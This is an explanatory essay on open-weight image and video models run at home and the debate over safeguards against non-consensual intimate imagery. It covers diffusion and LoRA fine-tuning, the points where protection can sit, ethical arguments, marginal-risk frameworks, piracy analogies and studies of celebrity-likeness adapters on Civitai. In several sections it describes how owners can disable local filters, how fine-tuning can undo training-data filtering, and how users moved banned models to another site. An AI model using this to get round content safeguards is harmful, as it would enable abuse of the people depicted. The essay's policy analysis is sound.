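# Image and video models that run at home without safeguards: the case for and against protecting ordinary people

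## How local image and video models work, and where protection can sit

An image model is a program that makes pictures from a written description, other pictures or both. A video model makes video clips in the same way, now often with sound. Most people use these models through a hosted service, where the model runs on a company's servers and the user sends requests over the internet. Some developers also publish the model itself as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. A copy running on someone's own computer, where the developer can't see how it is used, is a local model.

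People use local models for art, design and amusement. Some also use them to make sexual or nude images of real people without their consent, known as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), or sexual images of children, known as AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AI-CSAM). The company running a hosted service can refuse a request or close an account, but nobody has that control over a local model. Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about whether this lack of control causes enough harm to justify regulation, and about how much a remedy would reduce openness, privacy and free expression. Much of the disagreement depends on what a downloaded model is and what its owner can do with it.

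### From noise to a picture

The leading image and video models work mainly by diffusion, which *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical tutorial, sums up as "noise in, data out". During training, a program takes a real picture and mixes random noise into it, a little in one copy and so much in another that only static remains. *TRACE* (2025), a paper on finding the edges of objects with such models, describes the recipe. Write $x_0$ for the clean picture, $\epsilon$ for the noise and $t$ for the stage of damage. The noisy copy is then

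$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture survives and $\sigma_t$ how much noise goes in. A neural network receives the noisy copy and the value of $t$, and its task is to predict the noise. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, over a vast number of captioned pictures, until its predictions come close. Subtracting the predicted noise then gives back roughly the original picture.

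To make a new picture, the software starts from pure static, with no original picture underneath. The network still predicts noise, the software removes some of it, and this step repeats until an image emerges. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), in which the German company Black Forest Labs announces a new open-weight image model, gives timings for 50 steps in the basic version and 16 in a faster one. Many newer models use a closely related method called flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction of travel between noise and picture, but the difference hardly matters for questions of harm and protection.

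A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a component called cross-attention feeds them into the network at each step to steer the output. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) combined cross-attention with running diffusion on a compressed version of the picture, which sharply cut the computing needed and later made home use practical. Video models begin with noise across many frames at once, and LLM Stats' *Best AI for Video Generation in 2026* explains that the hard part is keeping subjects and lighting consistent from frame to frame.

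The same models can also edit photographs. The software adds noise to all or part of a picture, and the network rebuilds the noisy area to fit a prompt. Because this works on an ordinary photo of a person, how these models work matters even to people who have never used one.

Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. The weights contain no collection of pictures that someone could look through and delete from, and no list of permitted subjects. The image generator in FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion weights. Stored in a file, they take up 11.2 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 5.6 gigabytes at one byte each, which is about the size of a high-definition film. Anyone with that file and some freely available software has a working copy of the model.

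### No account, no log, no recall

Two releases from 2022 show which safeguards a company loses when it lets people download a model. OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April as a hosted service. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the safeguards that hosting made possible: OpenAI made users register, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, checked finished images, suspended suspicious users and kept updating the system. These measures were imperfect, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Stable Diffusion, released in August as a download, came with a licence and a filter for sexual content, but the filter ran on the user's own machine, where the user controlled it.

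A local model requires no account, so the developer does not know who is using it. Prompts and pictures stay on the user's disk and are not logged on anyone's server. The police may find them if they seize the computer, but no company will come across them. This privacy shields an abuser as much as it shields a novelist working on a violent scene or a patient who wants to picture a mastectomy scar, and no technical setting separates the abuser from the other two.

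A company can fix a flaw in a hosted model by repairing the copy on its servers, but Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can fully withdraw all copies of an open-weight model after finding a vulnerability. Comfy-Org's *MiniMax-H3*, a download page for a popular video model repackaged for home use, showed 10,365,210 downloads in one month. That figure counts downloads, not people, so there are surely far fewer users, but even a hundredth of it would be far too many copies to track down.

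MiniMax, the Chinese company that developed that video model, built the distinction into its terms. In *Any License Question Ask here!*, the company explains why it offers H3 worldwide as a hosted service but excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States from the open-weight licence, except for applicants it approves. It cites copyright litigation with Hollywood studios and unsettled regulation, including rules on people's likenesses, but its main concern is whether it can control compliance once the weights leave its own infrastructure. On its servers it can enforce protections for minors and filter content, while elsewhere it can only rely on the licence terms.

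### Fine-tuning, and why it costs so little

People who have the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples, so that it picks up a style, an object or a face. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less memory, for language models. It is now a standard way to customise image and video models as well.

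Most of a network's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, $W$, exactly as it was and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4096 columns, their product is a full 4096 by 4096 correction. But $B$ and $A$ together hold only 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as $W$, and training only has to find those. The 16 is the rank, which limits how complicated the correction can be. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), $B$ normally starts as all zeros, so that training starts from the unaltered model, and a scaling factor usually multiplies the product. The paper also reports that LoRA often does worse than full fine-tuning, though it tends to preserve more of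 what the model could already do.

On GPT-3, a text model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that LoRA could cut the number of trainable weights 10,000-fold and the graphics-card memory needed for training to a third. LoRA produces a small add-on file called an adapter. If every matrix in an 11.2-gigabyte image model shrank in the proportion worked out above, its adapter would take up about 90 megabytes, roughly the size of thirty phone photographs. A user can keep the adapter separate or merge it permanently into the model, and *BaLoRA* (2026) notes that a merged adapter adds no computation when the model runs.

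The formula is the same whatever the new examples show. An illustrator can teach a model their own line work, a shop can teach it a chair, and a stalker can teach it a neighbour's face, all at the same low cost. Few examples are needed. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method from September 2022, worked with as few as three to five pictures of its subject, as Kamachee and colleagues recount. When Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein, support for training LoRA adapters was available the same day. The ability to train a model on their own examples is one of the main attractions of open-weight models for designers, and it is hard to see how a developer could offer it only to them.

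People share altered models and adapters for them, both called model variants, usually on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face or Civitai. Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 LoRA adapters there in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Most people who want a particular style, or in some cases a particular person, therefore don't need to know how to train a model.

### From Stable Diffusion to MiniMax H3

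A research group at the University of Munich and the companies Runway and Stability AI developed Stable Diffusion, which was released on 22 August 2022. Its image network had 860 million weights, few enough to run on a gaming computer, and training cost about 600,000 dollars. Two years later, a team with experience of Stable Diffusion launched Black Forest Labs with a new family of models, FLUX.1, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* uses people's choices between pairs of pictures to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. It rates the early Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 455 and the open-weight FLUX.1 dev at 841. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means viewers would prefer FLUX.1 dev about nine times in ten.

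Open-weight video models matured in 2025. That October, Kamachee and colleagues searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month and found ten families, including Alibaba's Wan, Tencent's HunyuanVideo and Lightricks' LTX-Video. They thought video was reaching the point that still images had reached in 2022. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support* (2026), MiniMax launched H3 on 31 July 2026 and published its weights on 3 August. The model makes clips of up to 15 seconds and generates stereo sound with the picture.

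H3 now leads the open-weight video models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which covers video made from text, scores it at 1,159, ahead of Pika H3 Flex at 1,124, whose name suggests it is derived from H3, and LTX-2.5 at 939. More strikingly, H3 roughly matches two closed models at animating still pictures. In Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, it scored 1,184 in the summer of 2026, between ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 at 1,191 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash at 1,182. Those gaps are too small for the votes to show which of the three is better.

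Local models lag behind hosted ones more clearly in still images than in video. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open-weight model on the ranking in September 2026, stood 18th overall. It was 160 points behind the leader, an OpenAI model, which means viewers would prefer the OpenAI model about seven times in ten. FLUX 3 Image Klein arrived in October and beats Qwen-Image-2.1 in Black Forest Labs' own tests. One can still argue that local models trail the best hosted ones in still images, but that argument is now weak for video.

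The remaining barrier is hardware, mainly the memory on the graphics card. Developers reduce how much of it a model needs by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation) or by keeping parts of the model in the computer's ordinary memory (offloading), which is slower. The figures below come from a University of Virginia course guide, Black Forest Labs and the makers of ComfyUI, a program for running such models at home.

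| Model | Memory at full precision | Memory after compression | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 dev, images, 32 billion weights | about 64 GB | about 18–20 GB | University of Virginia |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B, images, 4 billion weights | about 13 GB | about 6 GB | University of Virginia |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein, images, 5.6 billion weights | 11.2 GB for the generator's weights | runs on an 8 GB card | Black Forest Labs |
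| MiniMax H3, video with sound | 123.6 GB | 42.5 GB, with offloading for smaller cards | ComfyUI |

A good gaming computer is enough to generate images. FLUX 3 Image Klein takes about four seconds per picture on an RTX 5090, a top consumer card, and under nine on the cheaper RTX 4070. Video takes longer. One Hugging Face user reported that a five-second, low-resolution H3 clip took four and a half minutes on a 12-gigabyte RTX 3060, a mid-range card first sold in 2021. That is only one test, and a compressed model on such a card may well perform worse than the version rated above. ComfyUI Wiki's *Unsloth MiniMax H3 GGUF Quants* (2026) reports that a week after MiniMax published the weights, outsiders had already compressed the main video component into files of between 6.3 and 20 gigabytes.

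### Four places for protection

Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a few developers release models, a few sites distribute them, and a larger number of modifiers produce variants. Some people run these models at home. Others use a website or app built on a variant, such as a nudification tool, which turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Open weights therefore affect many people who don't own a good graphics card. A safeguard is any measure in a model or its software that makes harmful output harder to produce, and it can have effects far down the chain.

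The developer is the first point where protection can sit, and has the most power before release. Data filtering removes a kind of image from the training data so that the model never learns it. Concept erasure alters a trained model so that it can no longer readily depict a chosen subject. A developer can also run the model as a hosted service for a while to see what people try before publishing the weights. Fine-tuning can undo some of this work, and how much effort that takes is an empirical question. Licences offer weaker protection, though opinions differ on how weak. Black Forest Labs describes its own as enforceable, while Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. Each is probably right about some users, since a company can sue a business with a public website but not someone whose use it cannot detect.

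A model-sharing site can act long after the developer has lost control of a model. It can refuse uploads, take variants down or keep them out of search results. Since a few sites carry most of the traffic, their rules affect many people. These rules do not affect files already on someone's disk, or an adapter that its maker trained at home and never shared.

Protection can also sit in the user's software or device, as a filter that checks prompts or finished pictures. Black Forest Labs supplies such filters with its open-weight models, and the licences for its most capable models require users to run them. On a home computer, however, the owner decides what runs. A local filter works well for an owner who wants it, such as a parent, a school, or an adult who wants to avoid producing an illegal picture by accident. To enforce a filter against the owner's wishes, the device would have to refuse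 software the owner chose or inspect private files, which would be far more intrusive.

The last place protection can sit is in the law and the remedies it gives a person depicted. Statutes can punish sharing an image, or go further with a creation offence, which makes it a crime to make the image even if nobody else sees it. They can also give victims a right to have images removed, and put pressure on the developer or the site. Most of these remedies start only after somebody finds the image, and one that stays on its maker's hard drive may never be found.

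User-side protection means protection in local software, on the device, or in the hands of someone who may be depicted. It covers ordinary people both as users and as targets. A user owns the computer, chooses the settings, and has privacy and free expression to lose. A target may own no graphics card and have no idea that a model exists, but can be depicted if someone else can get hold of their photo. Targets can't turn on a filter on a stranger's computer, but they can treat their photos before posting them with a protective perturbation, a barely visible change meant to stop AI models from learning from a picture or editing it. They can also turn to a platform or a court after a photo has been misused.

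An optional filter respects the user's choice but does not protect the target when the user means harm. A filter can also serve the interests of both. Kamachee and colleagues note that many of the people who make NCII are minors. A filter that stops a fourteen-year-old from making a fake nude of a classmate protects the classmate and may keep the fourteen-year-old from committing a serious crime.

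## The arguments of principle on each side

Some disagreements over local models would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people can accept the same count of abusive images and still differ on what an adult may make in private, or on whether a company should be responsible for what strangers do with a model it published. Other arguments sound like matters of principle but depend on a number that someone could, at least in theory, measure.

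### The tool and the wrong done with it

One argument against restriction is that the law should punish people who misuse a general-purpose tool rather than restrict the tool itself, because the tool has many lawful uses and whoever misuses it chooses to. The same argument applies equally to cameras and photo-editing software.

This argument works only for tools that really are general, such as the basic version of FLUX or MiniMax H3. A LoRA adapter trained on photos of one real woman, and shared so that others can make sexual pictures of her, has hardly any other use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues make a similar distinction in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They think it generally isn't feasible to stop general image models from spreading, but call a crackdown on models tailored for non-consensual intimate imagery "feasible and warranted". This concession is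 more telling because the paper's 25 authors are mostly sympathetic to open release, and some worked at Meta, Hugging Face or GitHub, which publish or host open models and software.

Even a general tool can be made with more or less care. Nobody can build a useful camera that won't photograph a naked person, but a model developer chooses the training data and can leave pornography out. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who openly release realistic video models without effective filtering or later safeguards "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm". If a company can foresee a harm and reduce it with little effort, it seems to share some responsibility, even though someone else commits the wrong. A defender of open models can answer that filtering makes the model less useful to a medical illustrator, or that an abuser will soon train the missing material back in.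 Those are fair replies, but they concern the burden of filtering and its effectiveness. The argument from general tools clears a developer of blame only for misuse it could not reasonably have reduced.

### Private images of real people

A second argument against restriction is that people should be free to think, write and draw what they like in private. On this view, using a model on a home computer is another way to exercise that freedom, so a picture that never leaves the computer is nobody else's business. American courts have given private possession some constitutional protection on similar grounds. The Garrison Center's *Deepfake Porn is Creepy, Disgusting … and Speech/Expression*, an opinion column, goes further and counts sexual deepfakes as speech, however offensive.

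The argument is strong for pictures of invented adults, since they depict nobody. Real people are harder. The philosopher Carl Öhman imagined a case in which B takes pictures that A has posted online and uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of A. The technology guarantees that A will never find out and that nobody else can ever see it. Öhman thinks most people would still say that B does something wrong. But this creates a puzzle, because three claims that many people accept cannot all be true:

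1. It is wrong to make the deepfake, even under those conditions.
2. It is normally permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about someone.
3. Under those conditions, the deepfake and the fantasy do not differ in any way that matters morally.

Öhman resolves the conflict by rejecting the third claim, arguing that sexual deepfakes belong to a wider system that degrades women and that ordinary fantasies do not play the same part in it. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, accepts that this explains why many deepfakes are so serious, but doubts that it explains what is wrong with making one. Kirkpatrick suspects that most people would still think the maker had wronged the person depicted if that person were a rich, white, heterosexual Western man.

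Kirkpatrick argues that making a deepfake of someone without their permission wrongs them, whether or not anyone sees the result, and compares it to trespass. Someone who walks through your house while you are out wrongs you even if they break nothing and leave no trace, because you have an interest in deciding who may enter. Kirkpatrick argues that people have a similar interest in deciding who does what with their face and body. A deepfake uses a person's features to create a performance that the person never gave.

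Two further cases distinguish this wrong from lying and from exposure. Suppose A owes B £50, and B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly £50. The sum is correct, but B has still wronged A by making a decision that was A's to make. Now suppose someone makes a deepfake that reproduces, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor performed and published. The deepfake reveals nothing new, but Kirkpatrick thinks it still wrongs the actor. This case challenges the philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, who think sharing deepfakes is wrong because it tampers with someone's social identity. Story and Jenkins doubt that a person who makes such a deepfake and keeps it private "does anything inherently wrong".

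Kirkpatrick's principle may forbid too much. People show hairdressers a stranger's photo, paint celebrities from pictures, draw rude cartoons of politicians and fantasise over yearbook photos, all without asking. Kirkpatrick replies that a painter or cartoonist uses their own skill and perception to depict someone, while a model simulates that person by processing their biometric data. Unlike a fantasy, a deepfake also leaves an object in the world.

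That distinction has some odd consequences. It seems to allow a gifted painter's lifelike nude of a neighbour but not a clumsy fake made with an image model. It also applies well beyond sexual images. Kirkpatrick defends satire in the form of a drawn caricature, so a satirist who used a video model to show a politician dancing would seem to need the politician's permission. Anyone who values political satire has a reason to want a narrower principle, perhaps one confined to sexual images.

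Others reach a similar verdict for different reasons. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes a form of objectification in which software fuses parts of different women into a pliable character who cannot consent to anything. According to Stone's *Claire Benn on Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn argues that using anyone's likeness in such material requires that person's consent. But Kirkpatrick admits to an "intuition stalemate" over private deepfakes and addresses the account to people who already feel that they are wrong, so it offers no independent proof to a legislator who doesn't.

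Even a legislator who accepts Kirkpatrick's view that a private deepfake is a harmless wrong would need another premise before making a law. Secretly breaking a promise is also a harmless wrong on Kirkpatrick's account, and few people want the police involved in that. Outside the thought experiment, the extra premise is easier to find, because nobody can guarantee that a file will stay private. Laptops go in for repair, couples separate, and people who meant to keep a picture to themselves change their minds. A real private deepfake therefore exposes the person in it to a risk they never accepted. That is a reason to make creating one an offence, whatever one thinks about harmless wrongs. But it is a reason to act against the person who makes the picture, and doesn't yet show that anyone should restrict the model.

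### Who decides, and who pays

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that closed models concentrate power, because the developer alone decides what the model will and won't produce. As more expression and information pass through such models, those decisions matter more, much as the rules of social media platforms do. Open weights let other people set different limits, so a rule against open release would leave the choice to a handful of companies. Casper (2025) likewise says that open models "diffuse power and influence", although most of the talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, is about their dangers.

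The benefit is limited, because Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to do little about concentration among the suppliers of chips and computing power. The argument still has force for pictures. If a hosted service refuses all nudity, a life-drawing teacher who uses it can only turn to another company, which may have copied the policy.

This argument is much weaker against a developer who publishes a model but leaves pornography out of the training data. If users can easily fine-tune the model to add what it lacks, the developer has gained little power over them, but has also done little to stop a determined abuser. If they can't, the safeguard protects more people but also gives the developer more say over what everyone can make. It is therefore inconsistent to claim that filtering is both useless against and oppressive to the same group of users, although it may well be useless against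 experts and oppressive to beginners.

Kamachee and colleagues think developers could greatly reduce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) without a ban on powerful open-weight models. Their position is closer to that of Kapoor and colleagues than it first appears, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, signed both papers.

Supporters of restriction can argue that it is unfair for one group to be harmed by another's freedom. People who use unrestricted models choose to do so and enjoy the benefits, but some of the harm falls on people who made no such choice. Kamachee and colleagues note that women and girls bear a disproportionate share of the psychological, financial and reputational harm. On this view, users and developers should accept limits.

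The principle is sound but does not settle what the limits should be. Driving also puts strangers at risk, and most societies allow it but require licences, insurance and compensation. By the same reasoning, developers and model-sharing sites might have to pay for services that find and remove images, or compensate victims. Money is a poor remedy for someone whose classmates have seen a sexual picture of them, which is a reason to prefer prevention where it works. But restrictions also burden people who have done nothing wrong, such as the life-drawing teacher. Losing a convenient tool is usually a much smaller harm than becoming the subject of sexual abuse, but it may affect far more people, and the fairness principle alone does not determine how to weigh one against the other.

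### A release that cannot be undone

When harm is uncertain, it makes sense to give extra weight to withholding a model, because the developer can still release it later but can never take back a release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this the "irreversibility dilemma" and concludes that it makes every step before release more important.

Delaying the release of a model's weights is worthwhile only if the developer might learn something that would change its decision, so a hosted trial has to last long enough for the developer to learn from it. MiniMax released H3's weights three days after launching the model, which left very little time to learn from misuse.

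The argument is also weaker once similar models are out, because a developer's decision about the next model can then change only what that model adds. For still images, the irreversible step came in 2022. Kamachee and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that video developers' decisions over the coming months could affect misuse well into the future, and H3 has since come out.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step framework for measuring what they call marginal risk, the extra harm that open models make possible beyond closed models or older technology. They applied it to digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

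| Step | What the analyst has to establish | The answer for NCII in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models | Photoshop had long made such images possible, and people had used one Telegram bot with older methods to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
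| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Social media platforms can curb the spread, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates takedowns of known images |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | Fine-tuning on a particular person, far less need for skill, and weak guardrails, with several documented incidents |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new defences could absorb the addition | Containing general models is not feasible, as many run on a phone or laptop, but action against tailored models and against distribution is |
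| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the answer rests on | Released models stay in use even if later ones are safer, and abusers can move to small or encrypted platforms |

They concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for NCII. Using the same six steps, they judged the marginal risk from automated tools that search software for security flaws to be low at the time. The framework can therefore find either considerable or low risk, which is some evidence that they didn't design it to excuse open release, though they were sympathetic to it. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

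The paper lists several limits of its framework. The framework does not weigh benefits against risks, so it can't be used to decide whether to release a model. It covers only dangers that people have already thought of. It may show that developers, model-sharing sites and social media platforms need to act together, without giving any of them a reason to do so.

Most later criticism concerns the second step. As a formula, the idea is simple:

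$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{risk with the release} - \text{risk without it}$$

But an analyst has to decide what the world "without it" contains. Almost any open image model adds a great deal of risk compared with Photoshop. One more still-image model may add very little compared with the thousands of variants already online, while a video model with sound might add a lot. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports measuring marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, but warns about baselines that include competitors' models. With such a baseline, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

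The worry is realistic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind for a policy that lets it justify deploying a model by how little risk it adds relative to competitors' models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel criticise OpenAI for releasing an open-weight text model in 2025 after concluding that it was no more dangerous than existing ones, a baseline they call "a moving target". Both cases concern general AI models and dangers such as cyberattacks, but the developer of an image model could similarly argue that it is no more dangerous than Stable Diffusion or Wan.

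Small additions also accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten releases raises total harm by 5% over the previous level. Each release looks tolerable, but together they raise harm by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and calls for companies or regulators to set a stable level of tolerable risk before comparing anything with it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging each open-weight release against the last as "a slippery slope". For NCII, a fixed threshold would mean stating how many victims are acceptable, which a company or government would understandably avoid.

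*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still use inconsistent baselines. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with any baseline, and a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, partly because of later fine-tuning. The history of image models supports this last point. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method, came out only a month after Stable Diffusion, so a careful assessment at release could easily have missed the development that put private individuals at risk.

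### Once one unrestricted model exists

Safeguards on a new model can look futile if the baseline is the least restricted model anyone can download. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. According to this argument, a capable model without safeguards is already available, and anyone who wants to make abusive images will use it. A safeguard in a different model therefore prevents no abuse and affects only law-abiding people. People make the same complaint about rules in general, that they restrict those who would have behaved anyway without stopping those determined to break them.

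The first premise is true and will stay true, but the second is doubtful, because not everyone who would misuse a convenient tool will look for an inconvenient one. Kamachee and colleagues reply that friction, meaning extra effort, cost or risk, reduces total harm even when it stops nobody completely. It prevents accidents and puts off people without much skill or commitment, which may matter especially for the many perpetrators who are minors. They add that a safeguard can help the law, because deliberately removing it is some evidence of intent. Early models also shape habits, because communities form around whatever is easiest to use.

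But some abusers clearly do move to other sites. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users organised to save more than 5,000 of them and upload them to Hugging Face. These users were committed, and it is hard to know how many less committed people gave up, because people who stop looking leave few traces.

### What online piracy can teach

Kamachee and colleagues cite online piracy as evidence that friction works, even though determined users can also always find what they want there. They report that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%.

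The evidence for that range is weaker than it looks, because it probably comes from one study of one kind of product. The source cited is *What the online piracy data tells us about copyright policymaking* (2023), a memo for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, by Michael Smith, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The memo gives a figure of "more than 14 percent", and only for e-books. That figure comes from *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (Reimers, 2016), which compared changes in sales of books that gained protection against piracy with changes in sales of other books. The 11% appears to be an earlier version of the same estimate. The study does support the friction argument, since Reimers found that most of the extra sales came from preventing casual infringement, with professional piracy playing a smaller part.

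Other research points the same way, though it suggests that blocking a single site is not enough. For *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, a randomised field study, Sivan, Smith and Telang built their own search engine to test whether making pirate links less prominent would change what people chose. Smith's memo reports that removing those links from the first page of results moved some users to paid content, even though the links remained on later pages. Smith's *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* examined court-ordered blocking in the UK. When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, users mostly went to other pirate sites, copies of the blocked site or private networks that got round the block. When providers blocked 19 major sites, former users of those sites increased their use of paid streaming by 12% on average.

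In Germany, piracy fell only briefly after the popular pirate streaming site kino.to shut down. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, in *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, found that new sites soon filled the gap, leaving the market more fragmented and potentially harder to act against. *Catch Me If You Can*, a later paper on the shutdown, compares the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three other countries and also finds that users quickly switched to other sites. On this evidence, closing one site does little if another is just as easy to use. For image models, that favours joint action by the few large model-sharing sites over a ban by just one.

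The analogy is weaker in other respects. Many of these studies measure legal purchases, and a 14% rise in sales doesn't mean that piracy fell by 14%. If a book had 1,000 legal sales and 2,000 pirated copies, a 14% rise would add 140 sales. Piracy would fall by 7% if each new sale replaced one pirated copy, but by 35% if only one in five deterred pirates bought the book.

A film pirate could watch the same film lawfully, but someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague has no lawful substitute, because the lack of consent is part of what they want or at least something they are prepared to ignore. That could make them more persistent. Pirates must also search for each new film, whereas a local model works indefinitely once installed, so the main chance to deter someone is before they install it. But installing a model takes more patience than clicking on a stream, and a fourteen-year-old acting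 on impulse may not have it.

Finally, the studies deal with links and websites, so they provide some evidence of what model-sharing sites and search engines might achieve, but much less about a safeguard inside a model.

### A worked example

An invented example illustrates the two sides' disagreement. Suppose 1,000 people are inclined to make NCII with a local model, of whom 900 are casual and 100 are determined. A new barrier stops 80% of the casual group and 5% of the determined group. In total, 725 people stop (720 casual and 5 determined) and 275 carry on.

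Some of those who stop will turn to another tool, such as an older model or a nudification website. If half of them do, about 362 return to misuse and the total rises to about 638. The barrier at first seemed to cut the number of misusers by 73%, but it really cut it by 36%. In general, with $C$ casual and $D$ determined people, of whom the barrier stops shares $s_C$ and $s_D$, and with a share $d$ of those stopped going elsewhere, the number still misusing some tool is

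$$M = C + D - (1 - d)(s_C C + s_D D)$$

The argument that it is too late to restrict these models amounts to saying that $d$ is 1. If it is, the barrier achieves nothing, whatever the other numbers are. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Assumption changed | Stopped at first | Still misusing some tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 725 | 638 |
| Only 500 of the 1,000 are casual | 425 | 788 |
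| Barrier stops 40% of casual users, not 80% | 365 | 818 |
| Barrier stops 25% of determined users, not 5% | 745 | 628 |
| 10% of those stopped go elsewhere, not 50% | 725 | 348 |
| 90% of those stopped go elsewhere, not 50% | 725 | 928 |

Making the barrier five times as effective against determined users changes the result by only ten people. The share who go elsewhere can change it by hundreds, and that share depends largely on what other tools are easy to get. The same safeguard could therefore be nearly worthless if one developer adopts it alone, but quite effective if model-sharing sites and nudification services also face pressure. The example also leaves out lawful users. If the barrier stops 362 people but inconveniences 50,000 illustrators, its value depends on how much trouble it causes each illustrator.

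The barrier looks less effective if we count images instead of users. Suppose each casual user makes 2 images and each determined user makes 100. Without the barrier, there are 11,800 images. With it, if half of the users it stops go elsewhere, there are still about 10,830, only 8% fewer. But if every casual user targets a different classmate or colleague, the 360 who give up for good spare 360 people.

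## What studies of model-sharing sites show

That example used invented numbers because nobody knows how many people make NCII with local models. Model-sharing sites are the best source of real figures. Each variant has a public page with its name, tags and usually a download count, so researchers can measure supply and, more roughly, demand.

### Models of real people on Civitai

For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt collected every model variant on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were LoRA adapters. An initial check suggested that almost all were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person, usually named in the variant's title. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no pictures,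 so they did not test how convincing the results were.

Supply was growing fast, with almost 2,400 new uploads in December 2024 alone. Downloads were spread across many variants. The 100 most popular accounted for 1.4 million downloads, less than a tenth of the total, and the others averaged about 390 each. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one variant each, though one had shared 975.

It is harder to tell what people did with these files. Nearly 5,000 of the variants were tagged "sexy" and 2,975 "pornstar", but only 46 were tagged "nsfw" (not safe for work, the usual label for sexual material). Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual depictions of real people on the site but did not clearly prohibit the models themselves, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. A variant without an explicit tag may therefore have been used to make sexual images, or only to put an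 actor's face in a film poster or a joke. Of the 100 most downloaded variants, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups, an imbalance that fan art alone is unlikely to explain.

The 14.9 million downloads can't be converted into a number of abusive images or victims. Someone may download 200 adapters and use none of them, or download one and make thousands of images offline. Adapters that people train at home and never share aren't counted. An estimate based on downloads could therefore be too high or too low.

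Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for model variants with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. They excluded variants with fewer than 250 total downloads on Civitai or fewer than 10 a month on Hugging Face, along with the developers' original models and compressed copies. On Civitai, they kept only LoRA adapters. They labelled the remaining 15,349 variants by hand, using names and descriptions.

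| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants in the sample | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants depicting identifiable people | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| The same, on Civitai | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |
| The same, on Hugging Face | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 186 of 1,286 (14%) |
| Share of these depicting women | 95% | 97% |

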